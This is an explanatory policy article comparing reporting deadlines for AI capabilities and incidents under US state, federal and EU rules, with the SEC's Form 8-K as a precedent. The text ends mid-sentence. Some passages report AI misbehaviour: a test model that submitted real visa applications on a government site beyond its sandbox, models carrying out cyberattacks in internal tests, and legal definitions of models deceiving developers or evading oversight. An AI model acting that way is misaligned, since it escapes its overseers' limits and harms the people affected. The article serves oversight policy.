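# How quickly should AI developers have to report a capability milestone?

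## What is a capability milestone, and what does a reporting window require?

A capability milestone is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, that is important enough to require a report. A developer must report the first of its models to reach that level, whether or not the model has done any harm. The usual examples are the ability to automate AI research, carry out advanced cyberattacks, or help someone make a biological weapon. The reporting window is the time the developer has to report the milestone.

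The duty would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws usually identify them by the computing power they use in training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The act, archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

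Developers do not know in advance everything a new model can do. They find out through evaluations, which are structured tests that range from automated puzzles to trials in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. A careless test understates ability, so testers put work into elicitation, which means using prompting, tools and further training to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced on 7 April 2026 and withheld from general sale. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), staff running the automated biology and chemistry tests gave the model software tools, studied its failures and rewrote their prompts to get round them. They also tested a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, and reported the highest score that any version achieved.

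The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, the level that a law or the company's own safety framework defines as a milestone. Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has dramatically sped up progress, for instance by fitting two years of it into one. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if it can do the same for expert-backed teams working on novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

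Anthropic instead described Mythos Preview's performance on cyberattacks. With little human steering, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned many of them into working attacks. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours.

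Judging whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds takes more than a test score. Mythos Preview had already beaten the top human scores on Anthropic's automated research tasks, so those tasks could no longer show that it was below the AI research threshold. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed that threshold, mainly because staff who used it every day did not find it close to replacing them, but was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model. It also acknowledged that, on a very literal reading of the higher biological threshold, many existing models already give "significant help". Because such thresholds are vague, a reporting duty based on them would be vague too.

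### Milestones and incidents

The AI laws that already set short deadlines attach them mostly to incidents. An incident is something that happened, whereas a milestone is something that a developer has found a model able to do. SB 53's term is "critical safety incident", and it has four branches:

- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
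- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm and the fourth requires actual misconduct, so a model that passes a demanding test of weapons knowledge in the laboratory fits none of them.

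Recent cases show how the two can overlap. SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. A letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office refers to an incident at OpenAI, after which that company quarantined an internal research model and held its largest planned training run. Such events reveal a capability late, because the models could mount the attacks before they did so. A duty to report milestones would apply from when the developer learned of that capability.

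### The seven parts of a reporting window

A reporting rule has to settle seven things, only one of which is the number of days. SB 53's incident rule is a useful example because it deals with all seven, although it does not cover milestones.

| Part | What it settles | SB 53's rule for critical safety incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Which event or finding creates the duty | A critical safety incident |
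| Knowledge standard | How sure the developer must be before the clock starts | "Discovering" the incident, a word the act leaves undefined |
| Length | How much time the developer has | 15, or 24 where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Unit | Hours, calendar days or business days | Days in the ordinary case, hours in the urgent one |
| Contents of the first report | What the developer must state at the outset | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved |
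| Later updates | Whether the developer may or must correct and add to the report | The developer may file an amended report |
| Recipient | Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or in urgent cases a suitable authority such as the police |

The length of a reporting window means little without the knowledge standard. Suppose one rule allows 15 days from the first test result that points to a milestone, and another allows 24 hours from a formal determination by senior staff. If the determination comes six weeks after that first result, the report is due four weeks later under the 24-hour rule, which looks stricter, than under the 15-day rule. Units also matter, though less. A 72-hour window that opens at 5 p.m. on a Friday closes at 5 p.m. on Monday, while a window of three business days runs to Wednesday.

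The required contents of a report limit how short the window can reasonably be. On the day of the finding, a developer can write two sentences naming the ability and the test, but it cannot produce a full account of methods and safeguards that fast. The choice of recipient affects how much harm a mistake does. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so only the company and the state see an error in one, at least at first. An erroneous public announcement would reach competitors, investors and would-be attackers before any correction did.

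### Where the idea came from

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (June 2024), an early proposal, called for a US clearing house to receive evidence of AI capabilities that could serve both harmful and defensive ends. Developers and others would report their findings through mandatory or voluntary channels, and the clearing house would pass noteworthy cases to people who could prepare defences. The stated aim was to give government and industry as much time as possible to respond.

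The proposal that put the public first came four months later, in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, which Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo published in TIME on 15 October 2024. Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a think tank, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI's governance research for the AI Futures Project, which he directs. California's governor had just vetoed SB 1047, the main AI safety bill of that year, which Kokotajlo had supported and Ball had opposed. The first of their four measures covered capabilities still in development. The public would learn when a company "first observes that a novel and major capability" has arrived, judged by the company's own safety plan. The company would disclose only that it had reached the capability, not how. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Ball and Kokotajlo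 thought the measure could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

They named no deadline. Of the seven parts, their text supplies a trigger, a recipient and a minimal first report. The word "first" suggests promptness, but the text gives no length or unit for the window and no provision for correcting a mistake. The knowledge standard is also unsettled. In an interview about the article, on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, Ball gave the example of Anthropic moving up a level in its own safety policy. The company would report once it saw the new level "for the first time" and was "really convinced of it", but those two points can be weeks apart.

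The evidence from 2026 suggests that relying on each company's own safety plan is the weaker part of the design. Anthropic rewrote its policy that February and stopped using the safety levels in Ball's example as its thresholds, so a trigger that referred to them would have had to change too. In its account of Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported the cyber tests separately from the tests tied to its policy, and stated that the policy had not required it to withhold the model. A reporting duty tied to that policy might therefore have missed the model's most consequential capability. The design's advantage is that no regulator has to write technical definitions, which Ball in particular doubted anyone could do well. He relied on protected whistleblowers rather than government audits to keep companies honest.

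### Models that stay inside the company

Concern about unreleased models comes largely from forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, before or around 2030. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) collects predictions from company leaders that range from 2026–2027 at Anthropic to 2030 at Google DeepMind. In the future it describes, a company first uses its strongest system internally, a practice known as internal deployment, to do AI research, because researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff. Faster research lengthens the company's lead. Releasing systems would help rivals catch up, so the company has a reason to release less, and some systems may never be released. Legislators and the public would then be judging AI by products well behind the most capable systems, at a time when control of those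 systems could concentrate power to an unprecedented degree, as Kokotajlo argued in the interview with Ball.

Reports due at release do not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. SB 53 requires a transparency report before or when a developer deploys a new frontier model, and it defines deployment as making the model available to third parties. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared the act with its counterparts in the European Union and New York and with a proposed federal law. They found that obligations attach mainly at release, although some of the texts mention internal use. They also explain that outsiders cannot fill the gap, because an internal model generates none of the user complaints, independent research or press coverage that a released model does. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state summaries of their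 assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. Under the default schedule, a company that reached a milestone the day after sending one summary could wait about three months before sending the next.

Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access. Internal use began on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the model publicly on 7 April, 42 days later. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the gap at at least six weeks. This is the length of internal use before the announcement. Anthropic may have known about the model's cyber ability for less time, since its testers may have recognised it some time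 after 24 February. Other models have been used internally for longer before release, including GPT-4, which OpenAI used for roughly six months before launch.

Even the release date was open to argument. The online critique *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* disputes that public deployment began only in April, quoting the company's statement that partner organisations had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement.

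Some models may never have a release date. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a system that Anthropic staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that the company had no plans to release. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic chose to describe it in one of its periodic risk reports. The company acknowledged in the same report that it was less sure of its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability.

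A reporting window would start at the finding rather than the release, and findings can change. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. On follow-up, each contribution appeared to be real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. A rule requiring a report within days of the first such claim could have led Anthropic to send the government a false alarm about automated AI research. Late in the evaluation, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. A developer that waits until it has resolved every doubt of this sort will be reporting on a system its staff have already used for weeks, which may be too late for anyone outside the company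 to act on the report.

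## What deadlines do AI laws and bills already set?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted reporting rules for frontier developers, and two bills in the US House of Representatives would add federal rules. The deadlines range from 24 hours to three months. Nearly all the short deadlines apply to incidents, so a developer that finds a dangerous new ability in a model that hasn't caused an incident can often wait weeks or months before telling any government.

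The clearest exception is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, which covers abilities as well as incidents, despite its name. Rep. Moran introduced it on 25 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, followed a month later, sponsored by Rep. Obernolte with five cosponsors. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported on 17 September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

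*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff, lists the deadlines for reporting incidents under the rules already in force.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Knowledge standard | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, incidents | In force | Critical safety incident | "Discovering" it | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, a suitable authority such as the police |
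| California SB 53, internal use | In force | The calendar | None | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Safety incident, much as in California | In the bill as passed in June 2025: learning of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories have followed it since August 2025 | Serious incident | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | European AI Office |
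| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | Model meets the "systemic risk" criterion | Criterion met, or provider knows it will be | Without delay, at most two weeks | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act, incidents | Bill | Critical safety incident | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief; "discovers" in urgent cases | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Commerce Department; in urgent cases, the police |
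| FRONTIER Act, internal use | Bill | The calendar | None | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act, outside verifier | Bill | An earlier safety finding no longer holds | The verifier's own determination | 7 days | Commerce Department and the developer |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Listed incident, behaviour or capability | "Knows, or reasonably believes" | 7 days; faster for imminent or ongoing serious harm | Commerce Department |

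### Deadlines that start with an incident

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, the longest ordinary deadline among the US incident rules. A large developer that misses it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours. Kodama and Chen describe the act as quite similar to SB 53 apart from the deadline and a requirement for more detail in companies' safety frameworks. Once the act takes effect, a developer subject to both laws will probably report to both states within 72 hours, since it has little to gain by telling California later.

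The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Companies that sign the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign and has to show compliance another way. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights. They have 10 days for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

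The code sets a shorter deadline for reporting a power cut than for reporting a death. One likely reason is that operators can still contain a disruption that is spreading, whereas investigators may need a week or more to establish that a model contributed to someone's death. After the first report, the signatory must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures.

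The laws and bills also differ on what counts as an incident. Suppose a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt. SB 53 would not require an incident report, because it counts a theft as an incident only if someone is killed or injured. An EU signatory would have five days to report the theft. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have 72 hours, because the bill drops the injury requirement for both theft of weights and loss of control.

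The bill's 72-hour deadline starts running when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait until it has finished investigating. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the sponsors drew the bill from a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft had allowed 15 days. The shorter deadline is manageable partly because the first report can be brief. It must give the incident's date, explain why the incident qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The Commerce Department could require more by regulation, and the developer could amend the report later.

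The bill does not define "loss of control", and how many incidents it would cover depends on how that term is read. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them. If the term is read broadly, Anthropic had lost control of the model and would have had to report the incident to the federal government within 72 hours. SB 53's loss-of-control provision would not have applied, because nobody died or was injured.

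The same requirement is probably why state laws do not cover the attack that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reported in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted this gap in September. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, its incident rules would displace those in California and New York law and in Illinois's SB 315.

### When a milestone is not an incident

The incident deadlines in SB 53, the EU code and the FRONTIER Act would not start if a model, following its testers' instructions, broke into a simulated corporate network that every earlier model had failed to breach. Nobody would have stolen the model's weights or lost control of it, and it would have deceived no one.

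Before a model's release, California would learn of such a finding mainly through the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use that SB 53 requires developers to send every three months. The FRONTIER Act would require a similar summary for the federal government, but developers could follow a different schedule only if the Commerce Department agreed.

Mythos Preview shows how slow the default schedule could be. Suppose Anthropic had sent California a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before staff began using the model internally. The next summary would have been due around 23 May, more than six weeks after the company announced the model. A seven-day deadline starting on the first day of internal use would have expired on 3 March. Even if Anthropic's testers had recognised the model's cyber ability only in mid-March, a seven-day rule would have required a report about two weeks before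 the announcement.

The summaries may also leave out the automation of AI research, the milestone that forecasters worry about most. The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. SB 53 covers much the same risks, and neither list includes automating AI research. A company whose model could replace its research staff would have to mention this only if it judged that the capability raised one of the listed risks.

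The bill requires the summary only from "large" frontier developers, meaning those that have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A well-funded company with no product to sell could train a very capable model and fall below the revenue threshold, in which case it would have to report incidents but not provide a summary.

#### The outside verifier

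The FRONTIER Act has one faster route for reporting information about capabilities, but it applies only to the top tier, "very large" developers. These developers have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over 36 months, so the tier probably includes only a handful of companies. Each would have to retain a licensed outside organisation to assess whether its safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptably low. The assessment would cover internal use, and the organisation would report at least every six months.

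If the verifier determined between those reports that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to alert the Commerce Department and the developer. The bill lists "emergent model capabilities" as one possible reason. The developer would then have seven days to tell the verifier how it planned to respond, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the plan. The plan and the opinion would both be due at the department within 21 days of the original alert. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

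This is useful, but it isn't a deadline for reporting milestones. If a model acquired a striking new ability and the verifier judged the existing safeguards adequate, the verifier wouldn't have to send an alert. The seven days would also start only from the verifier's determination, and the bill sets no deadline for the developer to tell the verifier about a new test result. The verifier could request records and would do ongoing monitoring, so it might find out quickly, but it might not find out until it prepared its next six-monthly report. Developers would also have up to a year to retain a verifier after the department licensed the first one able to take on the work.

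The delay matters because the bill would let the Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a prompt report, the Secretary might not know there was a possible risk to consider.

### A seven-day deadline for capabilities

The AI Incident Reporting Act would close much of this gap. A developer would have seven days to report from when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred. The list of reportable activity includes theft of weights, attempts by a model to evade human oversight, and near misses in which only luck or someone else's conduct prevented serious harm. It also includes capabilities of three kinds:

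- abilities that could materially help offensive cyber operations against important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or sophistication that could seriously threaten national security or public safety;
- abilities that could materially help people develop, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them, again at a level that could pose serious risks;
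- evidence that a model, "when unprompted", can materially accelerate or automate the development of advanced AI, where the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety.

The cyber and weapons clauses cover evidence from any source, including laboratory results. This appears deliberate, because the clause on evading oversight excludes some behaviour that occurred only because a test prompted it. The developer of the model in the earlier example, which broke into a simulated network on request, would probably have to report it within a week.

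Unlike a milestone rule, the duty covers every model that reaches a given level, not only the first. Once most frontier models can find and exploit software flaws, each new one could require its own report, and officials would have to pick out the important reports. The Commerce Department would have to issue guidelines within 180 days of enactment. These could set a standard that rises over time or call for only a brief notice when a new model matches an old one.

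The seven-day deadline might also not apply to new findings, because the bill covers only models and developers that the department has designated. The department would set thresholds and then designate those that could pose significant risks, giving particular weight to whether a model has the reportable abilities. It cannot designate an unreleased model by name before it knows that the model exists, which it would learn from the report. To apply the deadline to a new finding, the department would have to designate models by class, such as every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power.

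#### The words "when unprompted"

The condition on AI research could defeat the purpose of that clause, because the bill does not define "unprompted". If the word is taken literally, the clause would apply to almost nothing, since language models act on input and evaluations begin with instructions.

A looser reading is that the model must have taken up AI research without being asked, for instance by rewriting its own training code during an unrelated task. Such behaviour would be alarming, but it concerns the model's conduct more than its ability, and the clause on evading oversight might already cover it. A company that automates its research will do so by assigning research to its models, and this reading would not require it to report that, even if the models had replaced all its researchers.

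The condition makes more sense if "unprompted" means without step-by-step human direction. A model that is given a research goal and works out how to reach it would qualify, but one that carries out a method chosen by a person would not. Some of the early claims about Mythos Preview's research contributions failed this test. The distinction would also exclude ordinary coding assistants, as the drafters may have intended. These assistants speed up AI engineers every day and might otherwise trigger reports from every developer.

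Even so, the condition "when unprompted" fits badly with the word "accelerate", because a model can double the speed of human researchers while they direct its work throughout. A dramatic speed-up of that kind would meet Anthropic's own threshold whether or not people were directing the model. Congress could fix the problem by deleting "when unprompted" and specifying how large a speed-up must be. The Commerce Department could also fix much of it, since the bill would let the department add other capabilities to the list by rulemaking.

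#### What the developer must send, and who sees it

The department could set a deadline shorter than the bill's seven-day maximum. It would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, though the bill does not specify how fast. The first report would have to contain a "detailed description", but only of what the developer knows at the time, and developers would file supplemental reports as they learned more. The bill also directs the department to make timely reporting possible when the facts are incomplete.

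A developer could therefore report a worrying test result on the seventh day and explain that it was still checking the result. If the result proved wrong, the developer would presumably correct it in a supplemental report, since the bill has no separate procedure for withdrawing a report.

The Commerce Department would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report of an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. It would have 30 days for other reports, but the bill attaches that limit to supplemental reports, perhaps through a drafting error. If the bill is read literally, Congress might receive an ordinary first report only after the developer had added to it. The public might never see the reports, because the bill exempts them from federal, state and local disclosure laws. Under Ball and Kokotajlo's original idea, by contrast, the public would learn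 of a new capability when the company first observed it.

#### Limits on using a report against the developer

The bill would protect developers in return for reporting. Neither a report nor material created solely to prepare it could serve as evidence against the developer in a civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

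Hoefer explains that companies might want this because a candid incident report may reveal what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. A capability report is less incriminating, since nothing has yet gone wrong. But it shows that the company knew of the danger by a certain date, which could matter a great deal in court if the model later caused harm. Without protection, lawyers would have reason to delay the report and keep it vague.

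The protection has exceptions. The government could use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and anyone could still use independent evidence to hold the developer liable. Agencies could also use the information to respond to, mitigate or prevent a risk to national security or public safety. Suppose the government learned from a report that a model could disable power grids, and ordered the developer to restrict access to it. The bill lets agencies use a report to mitigate such a risk but not to regulate the developer, and the order would do both. This use of the report would probably be allowed, because under the bill the limits on use may not prevent agencies from responding to such risks, but a developer could contest it. The order would also have to rest on another law, because the bill gives the Commerce Department no general power to restrict a dangerous model.

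#### Penalties

The maximum civil penalty is $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate offence, so a report 30 days late could cost up to $60 million. The FRONTIER Act also counts each day separately but sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, so an incident report 30 days late could cost up to $30 million. In California, the maximum would be $1 million if a court treated the late report as a single violation.

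These penalties are maximums, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the department to consider how culpable the developer was and whether it had tried in good faith to comply. For the largest companies, the number of days counted matters much more than the basic amount, since $1 million is trivial to a business with billions in revenue. This also gives them reason to dispute the start date, because moving it by a month could change the maximum by tens of millions of dollars.

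### The EU's two-week notice

The EU already has a binding deadline tied to capability. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model meets the criterion for "systemic risk" or the provider knows that it will. The criterion is that the model has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as abilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models.

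In practice the deadline mostly depends on computing power. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. Developers allocate computing power well before training starts, so they can usually tell that a model will cross this threshold before they finish training it or test its capabilities. A provider may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but Kodama and Chen note that developers above the threshold must still meet the act's safety requirements unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

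Two weeks is a workable limit here because a developer can count computing operations in advance, though it cannot measure in advance a model's ability to design weapons or automate research. The drawback of relying on this count is that the Commission learns little about any particular danger from a notification, which shows only that a model belongs to the most advanced class. If the developer discovers two months later that the model can find unknown flaws in web browsers, Article 52 does not start a second two-week period.

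The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore argue that the duty to notify doesn't cover a model it uses only for its own AI research, however capable it is.

### Federal reporting without a statute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to give the US government their safety test results (CGTN, 2026). In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to collect information from developers every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, before the department had completed the rule. AGORA's entry for the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, now lists it as defunct.

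The current administration has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding. Auditors might find an unreported capability, but a commitment to audits does not by itself require a company to report one by a set date.

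In October the White House's AI task force declared that developers must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models, but set no deadline in hours or days. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

At about the same time, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. As Hoefer explains, the guidance defines a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if no one outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The visa applications appear to fit the first definition. A model that carries out a dangerous task on its testers' instructions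 has taken no uninstructed action, so its developer would have no control incident to report, even if the result far exceeded anything seen before.

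## How does the four-business-day rule for company news work?

A US public company usually has four business days to publish a short report, called a Form 8-K, after certain events, such as signing a major contract, going bankrupt, changing auditors or losing a director. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, has enforced this deadline for more than 20 years, while AI regulators have little experience with deadlines measured in days.

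No item on Form 8-K covers a technical breakthrough, so a public company whose model had just automated AI research could announce this on the form, but the list of items would not require it to. The form is still a useful precedent because the SEC has had to decide what starts the four-business-day period, how much a company can report in that time and who can grant an extension.

### Why the SEC chose four days

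Before 2004, Form 8-K covered only nine events, and companies had five business days or 15 calendar days to report them, depending on the event. They could hold back most other news until their next quarterly or annual report. The SEC's *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004) explains that this delay left investors trading on incomplete information and let anyone who knew the news early misuse it. Congress had also passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, requiring companies to disclose important changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis".

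The SEC first proposed a deadline of two business days, with an automatic extension of two more if a company filed a notice of lateness. About 85 organisations and individuals sent comments, and their preferred deadlines ranged from two business days to ten. Some argued that the extension would complicate the process, so the SEC dropped it and gave every company four business days. If an event happens on a Wednesday, the report is usually due the following Tuesday.

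The SEC therefore chose four business days as a compromise rather than calculating the deadline from the harm each day of delay causes. To check whether companies could comply, it reviewed about 68,000 earlier filings and found that 74% had arrived within four business days of the event. That figure relies on event dates given by the companies, which the SEC did not verify. It also predates several new items that require harder judgements.

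Companies' main objection was that a short deadline would force them to publish news prematurely. The SEC responded largely by requiring less disclosure. It dropped a requirement to report non-binding letters of intent, after several companies explained that few of their letters led to a completed deal. It also let companies file the full text of a contract later, and removed several requirements for management to analyse an event's effects. The SEC estimated that the changes would add five filings per company per year, at about five hours each, and cost $44 million in total across 11,800 companies, or roughly $3,700 per company.

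### Events with a date and events that need a judgement

Some of the events on the list have an obvious date. Others become reportable only when someone at the company reaches a conclusion.

| Event | What starts the four business days |
|---|---|
| The company enters a major contract outside its ordinary business | The agreement becomes enforceable |
| A director resigns | The resignation |
| The company breaks its stock exchange's listing rules | Receiving the exchange's notice, or notifying the exchange |
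| The auditor no longer stands behind its report on past accounts | The auditor tells the company |
| The company finds an error in its past accounts | The board or authorised officers conclude that nobody should rely on the accounts |
| An asset has lost value (an "impairment") | The board or authorised officers conclude that the company must record a material loss |

A company can influence its own deadline for reporting an impairment, which is a charge for an asset that has lost value. Suppose a retailer buys a rival whose sales then shrink for two years. The rival loses value gradually, so the four business days start only when the retailer's directors or officers conclude that accounting rules require a material charge. If they reach that conclusion while preparing the quarterly accounts and disclose it in the quarterly report, the retailer doesn't have to file a Form 8-K. It can therefore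 avoid a separate announcement by leaving the question until the end of the quarter.

The SEC dropped one proposed item because it could not fix the date of the event to be reported. The item would have required companies to report losing a major customer or a large part of that customer's business. Commenters said that customers often cut their orders gradually, and the SEC agreed that such a reduction "can be difficult to discern". It also accepted that customers might use the threat of disclosure as a bargaining tool.

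The automation of AI research could pose the same difficulty. Anthropic's threshold depends partly on the speed of progress, and a company might approach the required speed over many months, with no single day on which it got there. A cyber test with a fixed pass mark is more like a signed contract, because the developer would have a record of when a model first passed.

The two rows on past accounts suggest a way to limit a company's control over the date. When the company finds the error itself, the four business days start only once it reaches its conclusion, but a warning from the auditor starts them whether or not the company agrees. The company must show the auditor what it is publishing and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. It then has two business days to publish that letter. For AI, an outside evaluator could similarly start the developer's deadline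 by issuing a written finding. The FRONTIER Act's verifier would come close to this, but its alerts would concern safeguards rather than milestones.

The SEC also allows for honest mistakes about timing. For seven items that require quick judgements, including impairments, filing late does not by itself break the main anti-fraud rule. This protection ends when the next periodic report is due, and the SEC can still penalise the late filing. Companies also remain liable for misleading statements in the reports they file. The AI Incident Reporting Act's limits on using a report against the developer would better suit an early and uncertain report, because they cover the report's contents.

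### What insiders can do in four days

Even four days give insiders time to profit from news that other investors do not have. Cohen, Jackson and Mitts (2015), in *The 8-K Trading Gap*, studied how insiders traded their own firms' shares between an event and the filing that disclosed it. They began with more than 160,000 filings from a ten-year period and then filtered them, according to Beaumont (2015) in *8-K Gap*. Their analysis covered more than 15,000 filings and almost 43,000 insider transactions from 2004 to 2014, according to Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap*.

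Insiders' trades in this period could have earned about 0.4 percentage points more than a broad market index. Direct purchases of shares, excluding exercised stock options, could have earned about 1.6 points more. These are estimates of potential gains, because a separate law restricts insiders from profiting on quick purchases and sales.

The researchers also tested buying shares on the day a company signed an agreement and selling them just before it disclosed the agreement, regardless of whether insiders traded. Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap* gives the average abnormal return as 35.4 basis points, or about 0.35%, so prices were already moving before the public announcement. Insiders were more likely to buy shares on the open market when their company was about to reveal new agreements with customers or suppliers. The study did not establish that anyone had broken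 the law, or that the gap caused the trading.

In January 2020 the House of Representatives voted 384 to 7 to pass a bill addressing the problem, Mondaq reported. The bill did not become law, and members of Congress later reintroduced it.

A secret AI milestone could create similar opportunities. Staff who knew that a model could break a widely used security product might bet against the company that sells it. A short reporting window would reduce this risk only if the report became public, but the AI Incident Reporting Act would keep reports confidential. Developers would also need rules on staff trading.

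### Item 1.05, the rule for cyberattacks

In July 2023 the SEC added Item 1.05, which requires companies to report material cybersecurity incidents. It is the item on the form closest to a rule for capability milestones, because in both cases a technical team finds something whose importance may not be clear for weeks.

Suppose a company discovers on Monday 1 June 2026 that intruders have copied customer records. The four business days start only when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. If the company decides this on Monday 22 June, the report is due on Friday 26 June, 25 days after the discovery. If it files by then, it has met the deadline, and the SEC could object only by showing that three weeks was too long to spend deciding.

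The rule does limit that time. Companies must decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering an incident. The SEC had originally proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable", but commenters feared that this would push companies into conclusions before they had enough information. When it adopted the softer wording, the SEC (2023) gave examples of what would still count as unreasonable:

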